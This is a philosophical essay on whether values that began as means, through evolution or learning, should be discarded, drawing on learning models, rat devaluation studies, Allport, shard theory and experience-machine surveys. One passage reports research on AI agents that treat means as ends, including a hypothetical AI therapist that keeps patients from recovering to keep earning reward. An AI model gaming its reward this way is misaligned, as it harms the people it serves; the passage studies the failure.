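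Researchers have also looked for the origins of musical taste by testing whether other animals like consonance, the sound of notes whose frequencies form simple ratios such as 3:2. *Chicks produce consonant, sometimes jazzy, sounds* cites evidence that the human preference is partly physiological, and that some birds that don't sing prefer consonant sounds from early in life. But *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars?* found no such preference in budgerigars. It also reports that consonance made no difference to female túngara frogs, and that studies of rats have had mixed results.

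None of the three accounts of music is clearly better supported than the others. Each could be right about some kinds of music, since lullabies might have had a use that symphonies never did.

### Which tastes would an origin filter keep?

An origin filter that used the evolutionary sense would discard the enjoyment of music if Mehr and colleagues are right that it evolved as a means, and keep it if Pinker is right that it was never one. A song could sound the same to the listener either way. Someone who followed the filter would have to settle a dispute about prehistory before knowing whether to go on caring about music. Until then, they would keep most of their tastes if they started from Prum's assumption and lose most of them if they started from Wallace's.

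The filter would also keep the accidental, slight pleasure people take in the chucks in a frog's call, but discard their love for their children, because that love helped children survive.

Some tastes fit neither category. In Fisher's process, a female who prefers long tails benefits by having sons whom other females will choose. If that counts as a use, her preference was a means to attractive sons, but the sons are attractive only because females have the preference. The account of music as social bonding raises a different problem. If people first made music simply because they liked it, and selection later strengthened the liking because it helped them bond, then the liking didn't begin as a means, even though it became one.

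A defender of the filter could accept all this and consistently keep a taste that never had a purpose, since it can't become pointless the way carrying the car keys did once the chocolate was gone. But the same reasoning protects any desire that arises by accident. Suppose a man recovers from a head injury with a strong wish to count lampposts, and spends every evening doing it. The filter would keep this wish and remove his love for his daughter. The defender could add another test to remove the wish, but that wouldn't restore the love.

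The defender might instead discard by-products as well, arguing that selection built the ears and brains that produce them. PhilGoetz seems to do this when he traces every value back to the spread of genes. But a liking for birdsong never served as a means to anything, so the defender could no longer object that these desires began as means. He could object only that evolution helped to cause them, which is probably true of every human desire, including the desire to reflect well.

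A filter that removed only what individuals had learned to want as a means would be easier to defend. It would keep evolved tastes, whether they evolved for a use or by accident, and it would keep parental love to the extent that it is innate.

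## Are values learned through innate rewards only means that outlived their purpose?

A filter that removed only learned means could still remove a lot. Babies respond to warmth, milk and company from birth, but nobody is born wanting to play the cello or see a particular friend. If people learn such wants because they lead to innate rewards, a defender of the filter can compare them to the driver's desire for the car keys after the chocolate was gone. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on how learning from reward works and on whether the rewards have stopped.

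### How value spreads back from a reward

In the standard model of how a dog comes to delight in the sight of its lead, the learner stores an estimate V of how good each situation is, and corrects the estimate whenever it finds out what comes next:

V(now) → V(now) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the immediate reward, if any, and V(next) is the stored value of the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

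Suppose a dog's owner always opens a drawer, takes out the lead and opens the front door, and the walk then gives the dog a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at zero. The first walk raises the value of the open door to 0.5. It does nothing for the lead, because the door had no value yet when the lead came out. On the second day the door does have some value, so the lead gains some too, and on the third day the drawer does:

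| | Drawer | Lead | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one walk | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The final values are 1 for the door, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the lead and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the drawer.

Now suppose the owner goes through the same steps but the walks have stopped for good. A planner who knew this would recalculate all three values, and they would drop to zero at once. A dog that relies on stored values, which researchers call cached values, has to be disappointed before they change. The value of the door falls from 1 to 0.5 the first time and to 0.25 the second. The values of the earlier steps fall later, because the dog corrects each value only against the value of the next step. After two disappointments, the lead is still worth 0.68, and the drawer is still worth its original 0.81.

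The drawer is then a means that has outlived its purpose. If friendship or the love of music were like this, an origin filter would only speed up a correction that would happen through experience anyway.

People can usually plan without trouble. Yudkowsky writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. But people also learn from reward, much as dogs do, and they may not know which of their wants came from planning and which from reward.

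### The devaluation test

Psychologists can test whether an animal is doing something as a means to an end. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. They did this by pairing the food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food.

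Withholding the food matters because a rat that got nasty food after pressing could learn that pressing itself had become unpleasant. Without the food, a rat had a reason to press less than the others only if it knew that pressing had produced the food and no longer wanted it. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for did press less, so for them pressing the lever was a means to food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests found the two aversions about equally strong.

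Later experiments had more mixed results. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Some rats fell ill immediately after drinking, and others only after an injection six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. The first action looks like the drawer in the dog's case, still valued because it is further from the reward.

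A second experiment points to a different explanation. All the rats fell ill straight after drinking, but half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did perform the first action less. They had learned nothing new about the action itself, so a cached value should not have changed. The first action seems to have been a means all along, but the rats had to taste the drink to discover that they now disliked it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could cut down without another taste, so this step may not always be necessary. Even so, an animal may keep working for something only because it has not yet discovered that it no longer likes it.

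### Habits

According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), extensively trained rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want. Researchers usually call this a habit, an action that familiar surroundings trigger whatever its results, so it doesn't show that the rats value pressing for its own sake. Similarly, someone who sets off for the office on a Saturday by mistake doesn't want to be there. The devaluation test can therefore show that an action is still a means, but an action that continues after its reward is devalued isn't necessarily an end.

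Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce such habits in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training creates habits, and failed each time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one side. Students who had practised each response 33 times were no more inclined to keep protecting the safe wrist than students who had practised it twice.

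Two other teams also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but many of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training, so they concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, because they could take home what they earned and eat it later. In a new experiment with 107 people, they therefore used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money.

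More training again made no difference to how much people cut down on the devalued response. When the researchers sorted participants by how far they had adjusted, the more flexible group included 77% of those with long training and 56% of those with short training. A theory of habits predicts the reverse. People who adjusted least tended to dislike the devalued outcome less, with a correlation of 0.32 between the effectiveness of the devaluation and the change in behaviour. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations in the other two teams' data. So some of the apparent habits were probably means to something people still wanted.

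A second kind of test, in which responding comes to prevent the reward, has also failed to detect habits in people (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). People do show habits when they have to respond very quickly, but the same people usually choose correctly when they have more time. This suggests that in simple tasks a little thought is enough to override an outdated response.

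These experiments were all short compared with a lifetime. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making them less sensitive to their results, and suggests that real habits may take weeks or months of practice to form. A fondness for the sea might take years. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about deep attachments, but they count against the idea that people easily keep pursuing a means after the end it served is gone.

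### Can a means turn into an end?

Some psychologists have thought that means can lead to new values as well as outlast their purpose. Wilhelm Wundt described this in 1886 as the heterogony of ends. As Merz (1906) summarises it, acts of will have effects well beyond their motives, and these effects create new values. A woman might join a choir to meet people and find that she loves singing in harmony. She never wanted harmony as a means to anything, so an origin filter would not exclude her love of it, even though she would not have found it without first wanting something else.

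Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made the bolder claim that the means themselves become ends. An adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". One of his examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when high standards lose him money.

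His most striking example is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. Through caring for the child she comes to love it. Years later the child is a criminal who costs her money and brings her only shame. The neighbours blame her for indulging him, but she stands by him. None of her original reasons still supports what she does, and some now count against it.

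Allport also cites experiments, though several show habits rather than new desires. In one, a researcher put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, even though the ears showed no irritation under a microscope. This doesn't show that the rats had come to want clean ears for their own sake.

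The psychologist William McDougall had raised an objection to an earlier version of the theory. If skills turn into motives with practice, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. But adults have practised walking and getting dressed for decades, and they mostly do both as a means to something else. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it. Toddlers do walk for the sake of walking. Art, science and love can last as motives because nobody finishes mastering them.

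This reply fits the workman fairly well, but not the mother, who isn't trying to perfect anything. It also doesn't explain why people lose interest in many things they never mastered, such as the piano.

Behaviourists objected that old associations could explain Allport's cases. An angler who always fished in fine weather might want to go fishing whenever the sun comes out, because the sun has become a signal. Allport thought this explanation treated people's interests as far too passive, since a keen angler looks for chances to fish and overcomes obstacles to get to the river.

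A more serious difficulty is that Allport shows only that the first reward has gone. The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, but the sea may also have given him excitement and good company, and he may want those again. The mother's fear of the neighbours may only have kept her near her baby long enough for an innate tendency to love it to take hold. In that case her fear gave her love a chance to develop but was not its source.

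### Shards, crystallised strategies and social drives

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who study how AI systems might acquire goals, revived this argument in more mechanical terms with their shard theory of human values. When a baby happens to drink some juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the juice. After many such events the baby has a "shard", a learned influence on its decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as when juice is in sight. Later the child learns to plan, and its shards affect which plans it favours.

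On this theory, the child wants juice. The reward helped cause that want but isn't what the child wants, just as the spread of genes helped cause parental love but isn't what parents love. Turner points out that many people avoid heroin, although they know it would be intensely rewarding, because taking it would damage things they already care about. If reward were their real aim, they should at least be tempted. The theory explains this well, but it is still mostly a proposal, and nobody has identified a shard in a human brain.

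Richard Ngo's suggestion that strategies crystallise into values is similar, but he gives more weight to how later values depend on earlier ones. He compares early values to the genes for chlorophyll, which plants rarely lose because so many newer genes depend on them. A student might choose a career, a city and a marriage partly to impress his father. By the time the father dies, too much of the son's life depends on the career for him to drop it easily.

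One reply to Ngo was that many people never come to love the jobs they do for pay. The learning model partly answers this, because pay arrives long after most of the work. Suppose a month's pay is worth 1 and arrives twenty working days after the first day's work, with a discount factor of 0.9 a day. The value credited to that first day is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which a dull day could easily cancel out. The reply therefore leaves open whether people can learn to value work, but it does show that a strategy can be useful for years without a person coming to love it. A theory of crystallised strategies ought to explain which ones crystallise.

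Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, thinks human values come mostly from innate drives. In his view, evolution built social rewards into the brainstem and hypothalamus, so that people naturally enjoy the happiness of those they care about and the approval of those they admire. An employee may grow fond of a job because colleagues show approval every day, while the pay comes only once a month. Byrnes also points to twin and adoption studies, which find that growing up in the same home does little to make siblings' adult personalities alike. If parents' rewards and punishments shaped children's basic motives, a shared home should make siblings more alike than it does.

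That evidence has limits, because personality isn't the same as values, and upbringing clearly affects which religion people belong to. But Byrnes's view seems plausible for friendship. It also changes the argument about outdated means, because friends are usually still good company, so a person who values a friend partly because of such rewards is usually still getting them.

### When the caregiver leaves

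Other learned values last after the rewards end. Parents praise children for sharing and telling the truth, and many of those children still do both decades later, when their parents aren't there to see it. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated one way this could happen.

Their simulated learner moves around a small grid with obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receives 0.4 from a caregiver when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the square, because it is still penalized for each step and no longer gets a reward to offset the penalty. A second learner uses the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicts them. After the caregiver leaves, this learner rewards itself according to the model's predictions and keeps reaching the square as reliably as a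 learner whose caregiver stayed.

The researchers also had the caregiver reward the learner when another character reached a goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that character's way. The learner with an internal model kept helping in new grids after the caregiver was gone, while the ordinary learner stopped.

The learner keeps helping because its internal model is designed to learn only while the caregiver is present. It therefore treats the caregiver's absence as missing information, not as evidence that helping has become worthless. Children seem to do something similar when they don't treat an adult's absence as permission to lie. It is harder to say whether the learner's helpfulness has outlived its purpose. The caregiver wanted the other character to reach the goal, and the learner still brings that about, although the caregiver's rewards have stopped.

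Internalising values can also go wrong. When trained on a twelfth of the data, the learner moved in loops that scored well on its internal model but didn't reach the square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner just as the boulder moves. A simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, and would presumably keep moving them when there was nobody to help.

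### Getting stuck on a means

Even a slight mistake of this kind can be very harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider an AI assistant that learns what Alice wants by watching her choices. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Standard methods for learning from choices tend to fail to distinguish means from ends, and assign some of the end's value to the means.

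In their example, an ordinary state is worth 0, a means is worth −1 and a goal is worth a large amount M. The agent can reach the goal only through the means, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time for another chance. But it can stay at the means for as long as it likes.

Suppose that M is 100, and that an attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in a hundred. An agent that always heads for the goal then needs about 102 steps for each round trip. It gains 100 and loses 1, so it averages

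(100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 per step

If the agent mistakenly values the means at 5, it calculates that pursuing the goal yields (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means yields 5. So it stays there forever, and its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible. Valuing the means at just 1, a hundredth of the goal's value, would have been enough to trap it.

Marklund and colleagues prove this result only for their small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely revisit the end and can easily repeat an unrewarding means. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had learned its rewards from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who resists washing their hands for a minute is making progress, so the AI learns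 to count this as good in itself. Because a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, the AI keeps the patient practising for a minute at a time.

These cases are clearly failures because someone else has an end that stays the same throughout. The patient wants to get well, and the therapist's job was to help. Mill's lover of money is different because he has come to want the money himself. But if he also still wants to be warm and well fed, and sits in a cold house to avoid spending, his position is much like the agent's, because he can add to his savings every day without getting any of the other things he wants.

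Friendship seldom traps people in this way, because the trap requires a means that is unpleasant or worthless apart from what it leads to, and time with friends is usually neither. This may be partly why people are more willing to give up the love of money than their friends, although both attachments can begin with the hope of some advantage.

### Stale values and lasting desires

Some learned values are means that have outlived their purpose. A retired teacher may feel dread on Sunday evenings because school used to follow on Monday. Knowing that she will never have to go back is enough to correct the planning part of her mind. The cached value changes gradually with experience, so the dread will probably fade after enough free Mondays. No origin filter is needed to remove it.

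The employee who befriended a colleague to get a promotion still wants his friend to be well long after both have retired, though he remembers exactly how the friendship began. Unlike the rats, which had not yet learned that their situation had changed, he has had years to notice that he can no longer be promoted. His wish no longer serves that end.

He might still value the friend as a source of enjoyment. Suppose the friend develops dementia, and the visits become sad and tiring. If his attachment were only a cached value for pleasant afternoons, with a learning rate of 0.5, five joyless visits would reduce it to about 3% of what it was. Many people in his place keep visiting for years. Guilt or other people's approval may keep some of them going, as with the women in Batson's experiments, but probably not all of them. Where the desire lasts without such support, the person isn't making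 a mistake that more information could correct, so a filter that removed the desire would only take away something the person wants.

However, some learned responses persist even when people fully understand how they acquired them and don't want them. Allport describes a man who traced his intense phobia to a fright a locomotive gave him early in life. He understood why he had been afraid then, but he remained afraid. Like the friendship, his fear came from experience and outlasted its first cause, but he had looked into its history hoping to get rid of it.

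## Would pleasure be all that is left?

Many innate rewards, such as sweetness, warmth and relief from pain, are also pleasures. If people learned to want everything else because it led to these rewards, setting aside what they learned to want as a means might leave pleasure and freedom from pain as the only ends. Some hedonists argue for something close to this. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it, and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, friendship and knowledge improve someone's life only by adding pleasure or preventing pain.

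### Mill's "part of happiness"

Mill was a hedonist. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and by happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. But he acknowledged that people also want money and virtue for their own sake. To reconcile these claims, he argued in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that something can begin as a means to happiness and become part of it. People who love virtue for itself, he wrote, want it "not as a means to happiness, but as a part of their happiness".

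G. E. Moore called this "contemptible nonsense". In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked whether Mill meant that the coins themselves were part of someone's pleasant feelings. He accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory depended. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, thought Mill had only spoken loosely and meant that money can become a new source of pleasure. A miser, for example, enjoys knowing that he has money, with no thought of spending it.

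Sidgwick's reading makes Mill consistent, but it turns money back into a means, this time to the pleasure of owning it. If the miser wants the money itself, he wants something besides happiness. Moore also thought Mill had confused what people desire with what is desirable. A hedonist who distinguishes the two can admit that people want many things for their own sake and still hold that only pleasure is good for them. That hedonist then has to explain why people want so many things that aren't good in themselves.

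### How happiness could produce other desires

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton offered an explanation that a hedonist can use, and *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) builds on both. According to Brandt, people come to want what they associate with pleasure, and this conditioning is the only basic process by which they acquire desires. He didn't conclude that people want only pleasure. A parent may want a child to do well, even if past pleasures explain that desire.

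Railton describes how desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness and weaker when they lead to unhappiness. After some years, people tend to have desires that have made them happy, though most of those desires are for something other than happiness. Railton isn't a hedonist, and favours a view that ties well-being to the satisfaction of desires, but he thinks a hedonist could use this account to make a strong argument.

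Silverstein uses it to answer the best-known objection to hedonism. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain could feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, and many philosophers have treated this as a refutation of hedonism.

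Silverstein's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People come to want things for their own sake because those things have made them happy.
2. They want contact with reality because deception has usually ended in unhappiness.
3. People who aim only at happiness usually get less of it, so experience weakens that aim and strengthens others.
4. So people would refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing good for them.
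5. So their refusal is no evidence against hedonism.

The third premise comes from Sidgwick, who called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism in *Methods of Ethics*. An artist gets intense pleasure from painting, but only while absorbed in the picture. Someone who goes to a party to enjoy herself, and keeps checking whether she is enjoying it, probably won't. Sidgwick thought this made the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" but not futile, because a sensible hedonist will often put pleasure out of mind to get it.

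The argument depends on the paradox because conditioning alone seems to predict the wrong result. If happiness strengthens whatever desire led to it, the desire for happiness itself should grow stronger than any other, and people should be eager to plug into the machine. The paradox explains why this doesn't happen, since aiming straight at happiness tends to fail in ordinary life. The machine is a rare exception, but nobody's desires have had a chance to adjust to it.

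Silverstein goes further and thinks that if all our desires lead back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good in itself for us. He doesn't advise anyone to give up wanting the truth, since people who lose touch with reality usually suffer for it. But he would class contact with reality as a means, and an origin filter would give the same result.

### Who would refuse the machine?

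Silverstein accepts that most people want contact with reality for its own sake. Later surveys have raised doubts even about that.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. However, people often prefer to leave things as they are, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested for it in 2010 by reversing the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, his students imagined learning that their whole lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and decided whether to unplug. If they cared mainly about reality, most should have unplugged, but they split about evenly. When real life meant a maximum security prison, nearly all of them stayed.

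A person already in the machine would also lose everyone they know by leaving it. Weijers tried to remove this and other distractions by asking students to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. He had had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. A small majority of the students favoured the machine.

But Boris could expect far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could choose it for him and still think reality matters. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one in a machine and one outside. Hedonism implies they are equally good for the people who live them. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, similarly changed Boris's story so that he would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose reality for his own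 sake.

In Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, the question was again about the participants' own lives, and the machine was much more enjoyable than reality. Some participants also heard that their friends and family had all decided to enter machines of their own. The results of these surveys were:

| Choice | Participants | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
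| Leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Leave it for an unknown life | 24 students | 54% |
| Leave it for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Choose for Boris, with the machine more enjoyable | about 80 students | 45% |
| Choose for Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 people online | 90% |
| Enter a more enjoyable machine | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, with friends and family in their own machines | 101 people online | 32% |

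The last two rows suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. Participants in the last row would never have met their friends or family again whichever option they chose, and most chose the machine. This counts against the view that people care about reality in the abstract, but it gives hedonism little support. If people cared only about their own pleasure, it should have made little difference where their friends were, because the machine offered enjoyable copies of them in both cases.

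Rowland's result has a different weakness. When two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality gives up no pleasure, so even someone who is almost sure of hedonism has reason to choose it. If they think there is a 5% chance that contact with reality is worth 10 units, and otherwise none, choosing reality has an expected advantage of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* raises this problem, and also criticises the survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants explained their answers, and according to Rowland most of those who chose reality said in some way that it matters in itself. Only one said that it made no difference. It is therefore unlikely that most of them were hedonists who chose reality only in case hedonism was wrong.

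Some people reject the machine for reasons that the story rules out, such as fear that it will break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such reasons influenced about a third of those who refused in Weijers's first survey. The encyclopedia also reports that in Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the story in some such way, compared with 39% of other people. Such misreadings weaken the evidence from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, where 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they wouldn't enter and 13% said they would.

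De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and fear of risk may explain people's reluctance. They probably explain some of it, but neither explains why nine in ten people chose reality for Boris, who had no status quo to protect and ran no risk. Most people do seem to want contact with reality for its own sake, though many of them would trade it for enough pleasure. So the desire that Silverstein's argument tries to explain seems to exist.

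### Does the source of a desire decide what is good?

Silverstein's argument is strongest in its most modest claim. Suppose 84% of people would refuse the machine if hedonism were false, and 84% would also refuse if it were true, because deception has usually hurt them. Learning that they refuse should then not change our confidence in hedonism. So if the first four steps of the argument are right, the fifth follows.

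The same reasoning counts against his stronger conclusion. If conditioning works as Brandt and Railton describe, people's desires would trace back to past happiness whether or not happiness is the only good, so we don't need hedonism to explain why they do. A girl may come to love books because her grandmother read to her every evening. Her happiness on those evenings explains why she loves books, but it doesn't show that books are good only for the happiness they bring.

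Lin argues that even if people value what they do because it helped their ancestors reproduce, this doesn't make their judgment that reproduction is good more reliable than their other judgments. If a history of leading to happiness doesn't make happiness the only good, it also doesn't give a person reason to keep valuing happiness and drop the rest.

Silverstein also argues that people can want something for its own sake even when it isn't good for them. He imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. Smoking brings no pleasure, but the smokers neglect everything else and refuse a cure because all they want is another cigarette. It seems implausible that smoking is good for them. But the case shows only that a joyless craving isn't enough to make something good for someone. It doesn't show that pleasure is enough, or that nothing other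 than pleasure could be enough.

Some arguments for hedonism don't depend on where desires came from. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that nothing can benefit people unless it affects their experiences. If fame, for example, could benefit someone who never noticed it, it should also be able to benefit the dead. Yet Vincent van Gogh's enormous fame after his death doesn't seem to have made his life any less unfortunate. Bramble admits that the fame could have benefited van Gogh slightly, but he sees no principled reason why such benefits should always be slight. This argument doesn't rely on an origin filter, since it would work equally well if people had been born wanting fame.

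### Do all desires come from past pleasure?

The conditioning account is doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein relies on psychological hedonism, the view that people only ever pursue pleasure, and that the machine is a counterexample to it. This isn't quite fair, because Silverstein says that people want other things and that pleasure only explains how they came to want them. But the encyclopedia is right that his explanation needs evidence. Sidgwick remarks in *Methods of Ethics* that a similar claim, that all action aims unconsciously at pleasure, would be hard to disprove. People usually get some pleasure when they get what they want, so a defender can nearly always point to some pleasure.

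Babies' curiosity and interest in other people are hard cases for Brandt, since both appear before babies have had much chance to learn that they bring rewards. A defender could reply that looking at new things and being near people are pleasant from the start. Even if they are, a baby that turns towards a new face for the first time can't be doing it because new faces gave it pleasure before.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting, which moves an animal to get something, from liking, which is the pleasure of having it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a LessWrong post, summarises the evidence that the two can vary separately. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they don't, so researchers can measure liking separately from how hard an animal works for food. Mice with raised levels of the brain chemical dopamine work harder for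 sweet food but show no more sign of liking it. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of the neurons that produce dopamine, yet they enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do.

In a 2009 experiment, Berridge's group studied rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. Intensely salty food is pleasant only to an animal that lacks salt, so the rats had never had a chance to enjoy it. But their brains showed signs of wanting it the first time they encountered it while short of salt. They couldn't have learned this from past pleasure, so conditioning by pleasure can't be the only source of wants, at least in rats.

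Wanting in Berridge's sense is closer to feeling pulled towards something than to valuing it. An addict may feel it towards a drug they no longer enjoy and wish they had never tried. A hedonist could even take some comfort from these findings, since wanting without liking looks about as worthless as smoking the imaginary cigarettes. The findings count against Brandt's account of where desires come from, but they don't settle whether pleasure is the only good.

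Silverstein says that his argument still works if happiness explains only a large part of where our desires come from. That seems right for his modest conclusion, as long as happiness produced the desire for contact with reality. But his stronger conclusion requires all our desires to come from happiness. A filter that is supposed to leave only pleasure requires this too, because any desire with another source would pass through it.

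Some desires also last longer than the account predicts. Silverstein expects that if studying philosophy stopped making him happy, he would continue for a while, but that enough unpleasant experience would eventually end the desire. Many people lose interests this way, but Allport's mother and the people who keep visiting a friend with dementia seem to be exceptions.

### Pleasures that depend on caring

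A person who kept only the desire for pleasure might lose most of their pleasure along with their other desires. Joseph Butler, a bishop and philosopher, argued in his sermons of 1726 that many pleasures come from getting something we already want. A hungry man, for example, enjoys his dinner because he wants food. People who wanted only pleasure would have very little to enjoy. Sidgwick agreed that nobody can be very happy without "disinterested" impulses towards particular things.

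Butler's point doesn't hold for every pleasure. A newborn baby enjoys sugar without having wanted it before, and a pleasant smell can take anyone by surprise. The point is much more convincing for the pleasures of friendship and discovery. A father whose daughter recovers from an illness is delighted because he wanted her to recover. If a filter removed that wish, it would also remove his delight, leaving him with pleasures like those of sugar and warm baths.

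How far the point extends depends partly on what pleasure is. According to one theory, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it wants it to be happening. Every pleasure then involves a desire, though only a desire about the experience itself. Bramble rejects this theory, since it seems more natural to say that people want certain feelings because they are pleasant. Whether or not the theory is right, the father has to care about his daughter before her recovery can please him.

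A hedonist can accept all this and advise people to keep loving their children and friends because they will be happier if they do. Silverstein would presumably agree. But a hedonist who gives this advice isn't using an origin filter to decide what people should want. Someone who followed the advice would live very differently from someone who followed the filter, and would probably have more pleasure.

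### Pleasure and pain evolved too

The most serious problem for the hedonist is that pleasure and pain also evolved to serve other ends. Thorns hurt and sugar tastes good because these feelings steered our ancestors away from injury and towards food. If an evolutionary function is enough to make something a means, pleasure and pain are among the clearest examples. Anyone who excludes friendship from our terminal values because it evolved to secure help should also exclude the wish to be out of pain.

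The hedonist might switch to the learned sense, which keeps relief from pain. But it also keeps everything else that people want without learning to, so pleasure wouldn't be all that is left. These other wants probably include exploring, being near other people and at least part of parents' love for their children.

The deliberate sense is even less help, because Brandt's conditioning mostly isn't deliberate. A child who comes to love her grandmother's company enjoyed it first, and her enjoyment led her to want more of it. She didn't start out wanting pleasure as such and then choose her grandmother as a way to get it, the way the driver wanted chocolate and then picked up the car keys. So she had no earlier end of her own to return to by dropping the later one.

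To conclude that only pleasure is left, a hedonist has to apply the evolutionary or the learned sense of "began as a means" to every other value but exempt pleasure, and has to justify the exemption.

### Do we know directly that pain is bad?

Some hedonists, including Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) and Neil Sinhababu in his epistemic argument for hedonism, hold that we know the value of pleasure and the badness of pain from having them. A person with a burned hand doesn't need an argument to know that the pain is bad, even though evolution may explain why burns hurt. Sinhababu thinks that people can tell that pleasure is good by attending to the experience, just as they can tell that their experience of lemon yellow is bright. Our beliefs about the value of friendship or contact with reality don't come from inspecting an experience,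 so they can't be defended in this way.

This is a much better reason to keep relief from pain than anything in an origin filter. Few people in severe pain could seriously doubt that it was bad for them. But they may be noticing only how strongly they want the pain to stop, rather than a fact about value. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that a person apprehends as desirable while having it. If that is right, what we find by introspection already includes our own judgment that the feeling is desirable. Natural selection could have shaped that judgment, since an animal that found sugar desirable would have eaten more of it whether or not the taste was good in any further sense.

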